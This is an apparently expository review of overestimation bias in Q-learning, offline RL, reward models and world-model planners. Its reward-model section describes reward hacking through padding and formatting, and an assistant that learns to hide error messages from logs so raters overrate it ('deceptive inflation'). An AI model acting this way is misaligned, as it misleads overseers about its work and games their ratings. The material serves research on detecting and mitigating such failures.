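The small experiment probably makes averaging look safer than it is. Its noise was new at every update, so the policy could not learn which actions the noise made look better. A neural network's errors last longer, so an actor trained to maximise the network's estimates can learn to choose actions that the network overvalues. This is why TD3 needs a correction even though its targets contain no explicit maximum.

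### Does less overestimation mean better play?

Double DQN takes its second estimate from an older copy of its network, which DQN already keeps to stabilise learning, rather than training a second network. The copy shares many of the original's errors, so it often overrates the same actions. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) measured Double DQN's overestimation on 57 Atari games and found it in all of them except Montezuma's Revenge.

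Their own agent trains two estimates on different samples of its experience and uses each to score the actions chosen with the other. The two estimates share every layer of a network except the last. Compared with Double DQN, this agent reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and performed better in 47. Its average score relative to human play, taken over the middle half of the results, was 31% higher. It also makes half as many updates, which might by itself have slowed the build-up of errors. But when the researchers doubled the number of updates in a test on 11 games, it still overestimated less than Double DQN.

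The versions with the lowest estimates didn't play best. Giving each estimate its own network reduced overestimation so much that the agent often underestimated, and the improvement over Double DQN fell to 23%. In the test on 11 games, the researchers also gave each of these networks its own store of experience. The estimates fell further and the scores dropped substantially. Each network then had less data to learn from, so its other errors may have grown even as the average bias shrank.

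How much correction an agent needs therefore depends on the rest of its design. In Thrun and Schwartz's formula, the bias is proportional to e, so making the estimates more accurate also reduces the bias. A strong correction that is worthwhile for a poorly trained critic can be too much for a good one. Of their three versions, Nagarajan and colleagues recommend the one with the most shared layers, mainly because it is simple and works in many settings, even though it overestimates the most.

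### More actions and more agents

Q-learning can overestimate more when there are more actions, because it takes the maximum over more estimation errors. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, tested this on a problem with a single situation and between 20 and 80 actions. Every action's reward had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 updates, Q-learning's highest estimate was above zero and double Q-learning's was below it. Both estimates were further from zero when there were more actions.

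Double Q-learning's shortfall in this test is surprising, since all the actions were equally good. It may be because the agent tries highly rated actions more often, so an action whose early rewards were low by chance keeps its low estimate for longer.

The number of combinations grows much faster when several agents choose together. If a warehouse has ten carts with five actions each, the fleet has almost 10 million joint actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, apply the limit for normal errors from the previous section and get a maximum bias of

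σ √(2N ln k)

for N agents with k actions each, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in a joint action's value. With five actions, this is about 1.8σ for one cart and 5.7σ for ten. Four times as many carts doubles the limit.

This treats σ as fixed, which may understate the bias. Some methods the paper discusses compute the fleet's value by adding up a separate value for each cart. If the errors in these values are independent, σ grows with the square root of N. Each cart then adds its own overestimate, so the total bias grows in proportion to the size of the fleet.

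To counter overestimation, *QSIM* replaces the value of the joint action that looks best with a weighted average. The average covers the joint actions in which at most one agent departs from that choice, and gives more weight to departures whose effects are similar to those of the original choice. For ten carts, this means 50 values instead of 10 million. *QSIM* proves that the resulting target is never higher than the usual one.

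### Do overestimates last longer than underestimates?

In Q-learning, the target uses the highest estimate among the actions in a situation, so a low estimate drops out as soon as another action has a higher one. This suggests that overestimates should last longer than underestimates. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate limits on how slowly each kind of error can shrink. The limit for overestimates is never stricter than the one for underestimates, and in some problems it allows overestimates to shrink more slowly.

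In Lee's example, an agent has two actions that earn nothing and always lead back to the same situation, so both are worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate 5% of the way to its target. The agent updates action 1 nine times as often as action 2. The estimates start at −20 for action 1 and +1 for action 2.

The target for both actions is 0.9 times the higher estimate, which is action 2's. Action 2 is therefore learning from 0.9 times its own error, so on average its estimate shrinks by only 0.05% per step and takes about 1,400 steps to halve. Action 1's estimate starts 20 too low, but it closes 4.5% of the gap to its target at each step and passes zero after about 70 steps, when action 2's overestimate of 1 has barely changed. From then on, action 1's estimate is too high as well, because it has learned from action 2's error.

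The unequal updates explain part of this contrast. If the agent updated both actions equally often, Lee's two limits would be the same for this problem, although an underestimate of one action would still disappear quickly next to an overestimate of the other. Lee also stresses that these are upper limits. They don't imply that Q-learning's errors are positive on average, and the underestimates may last longer in a particular run.

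### Values that no available policy can reach

An agent can also learn a value that some course of action would obtain but none of its own policies can. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier called this delusional bias in 2018. It can arise when the function that stores the values is too simple to express every policy.

Suppose the cart comes to junction X, where turning left earns 30 points and turning right leads to junction Y. At Y, turning left earns 100 points and turning right earns nothing. The cart's value function is so simple that it has to rank left and right the same way at both junctions. The cart can therefore either always turn left and earn 30, or always turn right and earn 0.

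When Q-learning updates the value of turning right at X, the update uses the value of the best action at Y, which is turning left, so the target is 100. Turning right and then left would earn 100 points, but this cart can't do both. More data would not lower the target. Double Q-learning wouldn't help either if both its estimates used the same kind of function, because both would include the reward from the same impossible combination.

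The same problem explains a small example from Lu and colleagues that *ConQUR* repeats. The example has four situations, s1 to s4. Q-learning settles on a policy worth 0.3, although its value function can express one worth 0.5 that takes action 1 in s1 and action 2 in s4.

The problem starts in the situations between s1 and s4. Action 2 in s2 leads to s3, where action 2 has a high value, so Q-learning raises the value of action 2 in s2. But the two values depend on the same parameters, so raising the value in s2 lowers the value in s3 that led to the increase. Q-learning ends up with a compromise that takes action 1 in both s1 and s4.

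This loss doesn't come from noise or from a poor fit to the data. *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making* (2020) also links delusional bias to divergence, in which the estimates never settle. A more flexible function can express more policies, which should make the problem rarer. But as the polynomial experiment showed, it may also make larger errors where data are missing.

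### Actions missing from a fixed dataset

Missing data are a much bigger problem when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. The dataset records the outcomes of only some actions, but the maximum in the target runs over all actions, so the learned function has to extrapolate to the ones nobody tried. Scott Fujimoto and colleagues studied this problem in 2019 and called it extrapolation error.

A small extrapolation error can become very large when an agent bootstraps from it. Suppose the log covers a single action that earns 1 point per step and leads back to the same situation. With γ = 0.99, its true value is 100. The agent could also take a second action, which is not in the log, and the value function rates it slightly higher than the first. The maximum picks the second action, so the value Q of the logged action settles where

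Q = 1 + 0.99 × (1 + x) × Q,

where x is the relative extrapolation error.

| Extrapolation error x | Learned value of the logged action (true value 100) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 198 |
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 2% | grows without limit |

The agent never observes the second action, so nothing stops the growth. A loop like this helps explain the overestimate of 3.7 million that Kumar and colleagues found in an agent that already used the lower of two estimates. Taking the lower estimate removes only the part of the error on which the two networks disagree, so if both extrapolate too high, the lower estimate is still too high.

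One remedy is to lower the value estimates for actions that the data don't support, as Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning does. Thrun and Schwartz had proposed a similar remedy in 1993, which was to train the value function on invented examples with low targets where data are sparse. They noted that this makes overestimates less likely by making underestimates more likely.

Another remedy is to avoid estimating the values of actions outside the dataset. Implicit Q-learning, the starting point for Omura and colleagues' own method, replaces the maximum with an upper expectile of the values of logged actions. An upper expectile is a weighted average in which high values count for more. If half the logged actions are worth 40 points and half are worth 60, the expectile at a setting of 0.9 is 58. A setting of 0.5 gives the ordinary average of 50, and the expectile approaches the maximum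 of 60 as the setting approaches 1.

Taking the upper expectile can overestimate an action's value when outcomes depend on luck. The far aisle with the unreliable door is worth 40 points on average, but the upper expectile of its outcomes is 79, because most of the weight goes to the lucky shifts. Implicit Q-learning therefore first takes an ordinary average over everything that can follow an action, which gives 40 for the far aisle, and then takes the expectile across actions.

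## Do reward models overestimate the outputs optimised against them?

A reward model usually overestimates the quality of outputs that a system has selected, or learned to produce, for their high scores. As the system optimises the score harder, true quality tends to rise more slowly than the score and may eventually fall, which researchers call overoptimisation. A reward model doesn't bootstrap, or train on its own estimates, as Q-learning does. Its errors come from the human comparisons it is trained on and from how it generalises from them to new answers.

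### What comparisons can determine

The formula that turns a score difference into a preference probability is known as the Bradley–Terry model. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by maximising the average of

ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l)))],

where r_w is the score of the answer people preferred and r_l is the score of the other one.

As Liu and colleagues explain, engineers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. Training only this new layer would amount to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Anything the answers share, such as the difficulty of the question, would cancel out, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same question.

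The unit of a reward model's score depends on how much people disagree. If everyone always preferred A to B, a larger gap between the scores of A and B would always fit the data better, so the data would not determine the gap's size. To measure overestimation, researchers therefore have to choose a unit as well as a zero point, and studies differ in their choices.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled whichever answer this gold model scored higher as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the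 results with the gold model.

The researchers shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy's answers averaged 0, and set the variance of the gold scores to 1. Because the gold model's labels contained no disagreement, they didn't determine the scale of the proxies' scores, so the researchers rescaled the proxies to fit the gold model's preference probabilities on held-out pairs. If an optimised policy then scores 2 on the proxy and 1 on the gold model, the proxy has overestimated the improvement by 1.

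They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely, here with a widely used algorithm called PPO. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = average of ln [π(y) / π₀(y)],

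where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the new and starting policies, and the average is over answers from the new policy. The KL is 0 if the two policies are the same. If the new policy always gives one particular answer, which the starting policy gave one time in 1,000, the KL is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

For best-of-n, the KL follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. Any of the n draws can win, and the other n − 1 must all score lower, so best-of-n makes the answer n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. For the winning answer, ln u averages −1/n. If ties are negligible, the KL is therefore

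ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL | d = √KL | Average highest of n normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 |

The last column repeats the figures for the optimizer's curse with normal errors, in standard deviations. Each is about 1.3 times d, so if proxy scores are roughly normal, the winning score rises almost in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly linearly with d under both methods, although a straight line didn't predict them well.

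### Where the gold score peaks

The gold scores followed two different curves:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and depend on the proxy model and its training data. A larger b makes the improvement wear off sooner.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). It returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals bd. It returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

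Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, which takes about 148 samples, and the benefit is gone at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. Best-of-n can overoptimise, but losing the whole benefit may take far more samples than anyone would draw.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where the KL is about 10. The curve fitted the new data well. The curve for reinforcement learning is less plausible at very short distances, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

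Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The researchers compared only these two policy sizes, both small by current standards.

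Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so KL is a poor measure of how much each method has optimised. The two methods' gold scores were more similar at equal proxy scores than at equal KL, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### Noise and misleading features

Selection among noisy scores explains part of the gap. But if the noise is independent and normally distributed, the gold score should keep rising with the proxy score, as true value did in the 100-option example. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, so this kind of noise can't be the only cause.

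They attribute most of the fall to features that predict quality in the training data but not beyond it. Suppose the training answers are up to 300 words long and people's ratings rise by half a point per 100 words. The reward model may learn this slope and apply it to longer answers. If extra words stop helping at 300, it then gives a 1,500-word answer 7.5 points for length instead of 1.5. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

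Length can mislead a reward model even within the training range. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the model may treat length as a sign of information. A policy can then raise its score by adding words without adding information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives formatting and an authoritative tone as other examples, and argues that optimisation favours such features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

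### Drift away from the training data

The reward model learns from the starting policy's answers, but the optimised policy writes different ones. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show that this can cause errors even with unlimited comparisons, if no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Training then finds the setting that works best for the starting policy's answers, which is not the best one for the optimised policy's. The cart's software had the same problem when it fitted a straight line to a reward that dropped sharply near top speed.

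The assumption matters because enough comparisons would remove the error if some setting did reproduce human preferences exactly and the starting policy wrote every kind of answer at least occasionally. With a realistic number of comparisons, rare kinds of answer would still cause errors.

### Why low test error doesn't prevent a large loss

Engineers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons of the same kind as its training data. Suppose it scores 999 of every 1,000 answers from the starting policy correctly but overrates the other one by 10 points. Its average error is only 0.01 points, and it misorders at most about one pair in 500. A best-of-10 sample will include an overrated answer about 1% of the time, but a best-of-1,000 sample will include one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning could produce a policy that gives only overrated answers, at a KL divergence of about 6.9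 nats from the starting policy. The regret would then depend on how bad those answers are, and the average test error gives almost no information about that.

A limit on the policy's average error has to take account of rare, large errors. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) use an inequality named after Donsker and Varadhan. If h is the error in an answer's score, then for any positive number λ,

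average h under the new policy ≤ (1/λ) × [KL + ln(average of e^(λh) under the starting policy)].

The exponential gives large errors enormous weight. If the errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the best choice of λ limits the overestimate to σ√(2·KL), or about 1.41σd. For best-of-1,000 this limit is 3.4σ, close to the 3.24σ overestimate that results when the scores are pure error. So when the errors are normal, a small KL keeps the overestimate small.

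This protection fails if the errors have heavy tails. Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³. The average of e^(λh) is then infinite for every positive λ, so the inequality sets no limit. A policy can behave normally 99% of the time and give answers with errors above 10,000 the other 1%. Its average error is at least about 100, but its KL is at most 0.01 × ln(10,000³), or about 0.28. If it gives answers with errors above a million 0.1% of the time, its average error rises to about 1,000 and its KL falls to at most about 0.04.

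Many training methods subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. With errors like these, no fixed multiple is enough, because the policy can gain an unlimited proxy score with almost no KL while its answers get no better on average. A real reward model can't produce infinite scores, and the optimiser would also have to find the answers with extreme errors. An error above 10,000 occurs once in a trillion answers here, so best-of-n would almost never sample one. Whether heavy tails matter in practice depends on how large a reward model's rare errors are. Gao and colleagues' analysis of noise covers only normal or bounded errors.

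In their experiments, a KL penalty acted like stopping training early. At a given KL, the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores without raising the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The discussion so far assumes that the human comparisons are correct. But a person who rates an assistant's work may see only a summary or a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the rater forms a belief about what happened from the visible part, then judges by the return expected under that belief. The overestimation error is the amount by which this expected return exceeds the true return. Both returns are in the units of the rater's own values, so comparing them requires no starting policy as an anchor.

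In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose the rater values a successful installation at 5, a skipped one at 0 and a failed one at −5, and half of all attempts succeed. If errors are visible, the average rating is 0, which is also the true value of an attempt. If the assistant hides errors, a failure leaves a silent log. A rater who thinks a silent log has a 20% chance of being a hidden failure and an 80% chance of being a skipped installation rates it at −1. The average rating then rises to 2, while the true value stays at 0. Training would therefore favour hiding errors, even if this made them somewhat harder to repair.

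Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the policy increases the rater's overestimation and gets a better rating. They also describe an opposite problem, overjustification, in which the policy gives up some true return to stop the rater from underestimating it. For example, a suspicious rater may assume from a silent log that the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to fill the log with details that the rater would rather not read.

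They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if the policy with the best ratings is not truly optimal, the truly optimal policy doesn't get the best ratings, and what happened fully determines what the rater sees. For any policy, the rated return minus the true return equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the policy with the best ratings than for the optimal policy, because its rated return is higher and its true return is lower. It must therefore have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate, so partial observation can lead to a bad policy without any overestimation.

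Raters' judgements would be right on average if they reasoned perfectly, understood the environment and knew exactly which policy had produced the log, but in practice they don't know the policy. Lang and colleagues tried building the rater's beliefs into the reward model's training. They tested this in four small simulations where ordinary training chose a suboptimal policy. Their method led to the optimal policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, several different sets of values fitted the ratings equally well. The simulated raters' beliefs were known exactly, which would be hard to arrange with real people.

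Gold-model experiments can't detect errors in the labels themselves, because the gold model both supplies the labels and defines the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study, and mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### Ensembles

One way to reduce overoptimisation is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. To combine the scores, they compared the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and replaced human raters with a gold model with 7 billion. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate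 human disagreement.

They plotted proxy and gold scores on separate axes and counted a fall in the gold score after an earlier peak as overoptimisation. With best-of-n, the gold score did not fall this way when they used the ensemble's lowest score or penalised variance, even at n = 12,500. It did fall when they used the plain mean and the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

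With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

An ensemble, like the lower of two value estimates in Q-learning, can correct errors only where its members disagree. If an answer is worth 1 point, and four models score it at 1 while the fifth gives it 6, the lowest score is correct and the mean minus half the variance is 0. But if all five have learned to reward length, and score the padded answer from the earlier example between 7.3 and 7.7, the lowest score is still 5.8 points too high and the variance penalty is only about 0.01. Models trained on the same comparisons from the same pretrained model are likely to share such errors.

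### Retraining in rounds

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score is

k × (d/k) × [a − b·ln(d/k)] = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

The benefit of k rounds over a single round is therefore b·d·ln k. The second round adds 0.69bd, but the fourth adds only 0.29bd.

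In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added labels for answers to 1,000 instructions. The gap between average proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds, and the improvements levelled off after the third. In the first round, the gold score became negative at KL values above about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive when they restarted the policy from its original version each round.

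Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. It also gave the reward model four times as much data by the end, which would have helped by itself. But using only the newest comparisons also clearly improved on the first round, so the extra data doesn't explain the whole benefit.

Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. This suggests that a better reward model can't always repair a policy that an earlier reward model has damaged. The best-performing method therefore didn't match Gao and colleagues' assumption that each round continues from the last.

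Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after standardising them to remove differences in zero point and unit. At high KL, the distributions moved apart in every round, fastest in the first. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every version they tried.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues update the reward model without new labels. They give each old comparison a weight equal to

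[π(A) × π(B)] / [π₀(A) × π₀(B)],

where A and B are the two answers. If the current policy is ten times as likely as the starting policy to write each answer, the comparison counts 100 times as much. The reward model then fits best where the current policy's answers lie. Ideally, engineers would retrain it after every policy update, but this would take too much computation, so the method retrains it in a few stages.

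The researchers report better results than standard PPO and several other methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method is less reliable when the weights are very unequal. If one comparison in 100 has a weight of 100 and the others have weights near zero, a dataset of 1,000 comparisons is about as informative as ten equally weighted ones. The researchers' upper bound on the error grows with the largest possible weight, and they describe ways to make the weights more equal, though these introduce some bias. Reweighting also can't show what people think of a kind of answer that never appeared in the comparisons.

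### Robust optimisation

Wang, Liu and Blanchet compared two ways of preparing for errors in the reward model. Both assume that the true scores for each question may differ from the proxy scores by up to δ points in total. The standard pessimistic method chooses the policy with the highest average score in the worst case. The worst case for any policy is that its most frequent answer is overrated by δ, so the method spreads probability over several answers. The alternative minimises the policy's largest possible regret.

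Suppose three answers have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. The pessimistic method gives the first two answers equal probability, even though the first has a higher proxy score. The regret-based method gives the first answer a probability of 75% and the second 25%. Its regret is at most 0.75, compared with 1.5 for the equal split. The researchers prove that if the proxy ranks the answers correctly, the regret-based choice is always at least as good as the pessimistic one.

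They tested both methods on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table shows each method's highest gold score and its proxy score at the same point. GRPO is a variant of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same question.

| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
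| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Standard pessimistic method | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Regret-based method | 1.43 | 2.53 |

All scores are gains over the starting policy. This sets both reward models to zero at the start but doesn't give them the same unit, so the gap between 2.35 and 1.20 is only a rough measure of PPO's overestimate.

The standard pessimistic method did much worse than PPO, and both ensembles also did worse. This doesn't necessarily contradict Coste and colleagues, who mainly compared gold scores after a fixed amount of optimisation. A cautious method can have a lower peak and still finish ahead if the other method's score falls further after peaking. Without a gold model, a developer may not know when to stop optimising, so the final score can matter more than the peak.

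The regret-based method's lead also depended on its implementation. The version in the table spreads its correction over several answers and allows for larger errors as the KL grows. A simpler version peaked at 1.17, slightly below PPO. The researchers also used a stronger reward model to choose the initial size of δ and tune the other settings, so setting up the method requires some access to a better measure of quality.

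## Do planners overestimate what their plans will achieve?

A planner can overestimate what its plans will achieve even if it scores every outcome correctly, because it also has to predict which outcome its actions will produce. The few studies that directly compare planners' predicted rewards with the rewards they achieved found that the predictions were too high. The causes include errors in the world model, plans that depend on knowledge or luck the agent doesn't have, and wrong value estimates for the states where plans end.

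Many planners score a sequence of H actions as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·V(s_H),

where the r terms are the rewards the world model predicts, s_H is the last state it predicts, and V is a learned value function that estimates everything after that. The planner compares many sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again from wherever it ends up. It therefore faces the optimizer's curse at every step.

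### Exploiting a wrong model

Suppose the warehouse cart's world model is accurate except for one gap between two shelves, which the model shows as open although a pillar blocks it. Most routes avoid the gap, so the model predicts them well. But a planner that compares thousands of routes will find the shortcut through the gap and choose it. Researchers call this model exploitation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a world model as exploitable if it gives one policy a higher value than another whose real value is higher. This is Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, with world models in place of reward functions.

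Inflating values and ranking them wrongly are separate errors. Program B in the warehouse example inflated every aisle's value but still ranked the aisles correctly. If the near aisle is worth 60 points and the far aisle 40, a model that predicts 30 for the near aisle and 40 for the far one reverses the order without inflating either value. The cart goes to the far aisle and earns the predicted 40 points, 20 fewer than it would have earned in the near aisle.

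The two are related, however. A planner picks the option with the highest estimate, so

regret ≤ (overestimate of the chosen option) + (underestimate of the best option).

A planner with a large regret must therefore have overrated its choice, underrated the best alternative, or both.

The paper proves that exploitation is almost unavoidable if policies can vary continuously, for example by turning left with a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.50. Unless all policies have equal value in the model or in reality, the model either ranks every pair of policies correctly or reverses at least one pair. In the proof, if some small change to a policy raises its value in the model but lowers its value in reality, or vice versa, the model reverses the order of the original and changed policies. If no small change does this, the two values always rise and fall together, and the paper shows that the model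 must then rank all policies correctly.

The result still holds if the planner chooses only among nearly optimal policies, or only among policies that rarely act at random. But it sets no minimum size for the reversal, so the two policies may differ so little that choosing the wrong one loses almost no reward.

A planner that compares a finite list of policies may avoid exploitation, but the paper gives no general condition that guarantees this. For reward functions, mild conditions guarantee that some imperfect proxy reward exists that never reverses the ranking of any two policies on such a list. A counterexample in the paper shows that those conditions don't guarantee the same for world models.

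### How far ahead a planner can safely look

To rule out large reversals, the paper derives a safe planning horizon. Let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities. More precisely, it is the largest difference between the predicted and real probability of any set of next states, for the worst combination of state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

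H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count for much. As long as it is no greater than H, one policy can't be better than another by more than ε in the model and worse by more than ε in reality.

| Largest probability error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Largest safe discount factor γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 steps | 0.76 |
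| 1% | 11 steps | 0.91 |
| 0.01% | 101 steps | 0.99 |

For small errors, H is at least √(ε/δ), and usually not much more. Planning twice as far ahead therefore requires cutting the error to about a quarter. With an error of 1% and γ = 0.99, the theorem allows reversals of up to about 50 points, while the most any policy can be worth is 100.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and δ depends on the single worst prediction. If the model is completely wrong about one state, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 falls to two steps, even if no sensible policy visits that state. Learned models are often very wrong about states missing from their training data, so the formula may be a poor guide to how far a real planner can safely look ahead.

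Average error has a different weakness, because it gives errors that don't affect any decision the same weight as errors that do. Wang, Fan and Huang tested this in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), using a small grid game where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The state also includes distractions, such as a randomly moving object. They added noise to the predictions of two models so that the models' total errors were within 1% of each other. The planner reached the goal 97% of the time with the model whose added noise affected only the distractions, but 37% of the time with the model whose added noise mostly affected the agent, key and door.

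Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, but it was −0.84 when the researchers counted only errors in the parts of the state that mattered. Their planner was designed to ignore the distractions, so errors in them could not affect its success. Such errors could still mislead a planner that compares whole images.

### Missed plans and overrated plans

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied planners that compare whole images. These planners predict what a camera would show after a sequence of actions, and score the sequence by the distance between that prediction and an image of the goal. This distance is called the cost, so a planner is too optimistic if the real cost is higher than the predicted cost.

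The planners search by the cross-entropy method. They sample a few hundred action sequences, keep the best few, sample new sequences near those, and repeat. The researchers call it a search failure when a planner never tries a good sequence, and a scoring failure when it gives a bad sequence a better score than a good one. To find out which had happened, they used the planner's scoring function to score a sequence known to solve the task. If this sequence scored better than everything the planner had tried, they counted a search failure.

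| Task and world model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| Pushing a block, JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Passing through a door in a wall, DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Robot-arm tasks (Metaworld), DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |

The first three planners therefore failed mainly because they missed good plans. On the robot-arm tasks, the planner chose plans whose costs the model underestimated. The plan with the lowest predicted cost failed on 68 tasks, and in every case the real cost was higher than predicted, typically 2.3 times as high.

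Looking only at failures exaggerates the average gap, because plans that went worse than predicted are more likely to fail. But the predicted costs were also poor at telling successes from failures. Costs computed from what really happened were lower for successful plans than for failed plans on the same task in 98% of comparisons. With costs computed from the predicted images, this fell to 25%, which is worse than guessing. The model also underrated the known solutions, predicting a cost of 0.58 for them when their real cost was 0. It predicted 0.32 for the plans the planner chose.

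A longer search should help if the planner misses good plans, but not if it overrates bad ones. Jia and colleagues tested this by sampling four times as many action sequences. In the block-pushing task, successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. With DINO-WM, the longer search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 robot-arm tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM, successes on the robot-arm tasks rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

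The researchers also kept the block-pushing task and the planner the same but made the model worse by storing the numbers in DINO-WM's prediction network less precisely, with as few as three bits each. Scoring failures rose from 22% of all failures at full precision to 80% at six bits and 100% at three. This is good evidence that how a planner fails depends on the model's errors and not just on the type of task.

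If the model's scores are unreliable, ignoring them can work better. For 168 new robot-arm tasks, the researchers retrieved 30 recorded movements from similar demonstrations. Averaging the 30 movements and carrying out the result solved 127 tasks, while letting a model choose one of the 30 solved at most 87. Averaging did much worse than planning in two other tasks, where the path had to be precise. In one of them, only 3 of 64 attempts with averaging got through a door, because the recorded movements reached it at different times.

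### Plans that assume knowledge

A planner with a perfect world model can still overestimate its reward if it treats an unknown fact as known. Suppose a crate worth 100 points is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the cart has time to open only one. A planner might solve the two cases separately and average the results. Opening the left door earns 100 points if the crate is on the left, and opening the right door earns 100 if it is on the right, so the planner's estimate is 100 points.

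But the cart doesn't know which case it is in, so it has to choose the same door in both. Whichever door it picks, it earns 50 points on average. In general, if p(w) is the probability of case w and R(a, w) is the return from plan a in that case, then

Σ p(w) × max R(a, w) ≥ max Σ p(w) × R(a, w),

where each maximum is over plans. The left side lets the planner pick a different plan for each case, while the right side makes it use one plan for all of them. The difference, here 50 points, is what it would be worth to know the location in advance. With ten doors, the planner would still report 100 but could reach only 10.

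This overestimate also makes the planner undervalue information. Suppose the cart could look behind the doors first for a 5-point penalty. If it looked, it could open the right door and finish with 95 points. But the planner predicts 100 points without looking, so the cart goes straight to a door and gets 50 on average. The planner would also reject a different task that guarantees 60 points.

Replanning at every step doesn't help, because the planner repeats the same calculation until it has opened a door. A better model of the doors doesn't help either. The planner has to compare complete policies in which each choice depends only on what the cart will have observed by that point. This usually takes much more computation, which makes the shortcut attractive.

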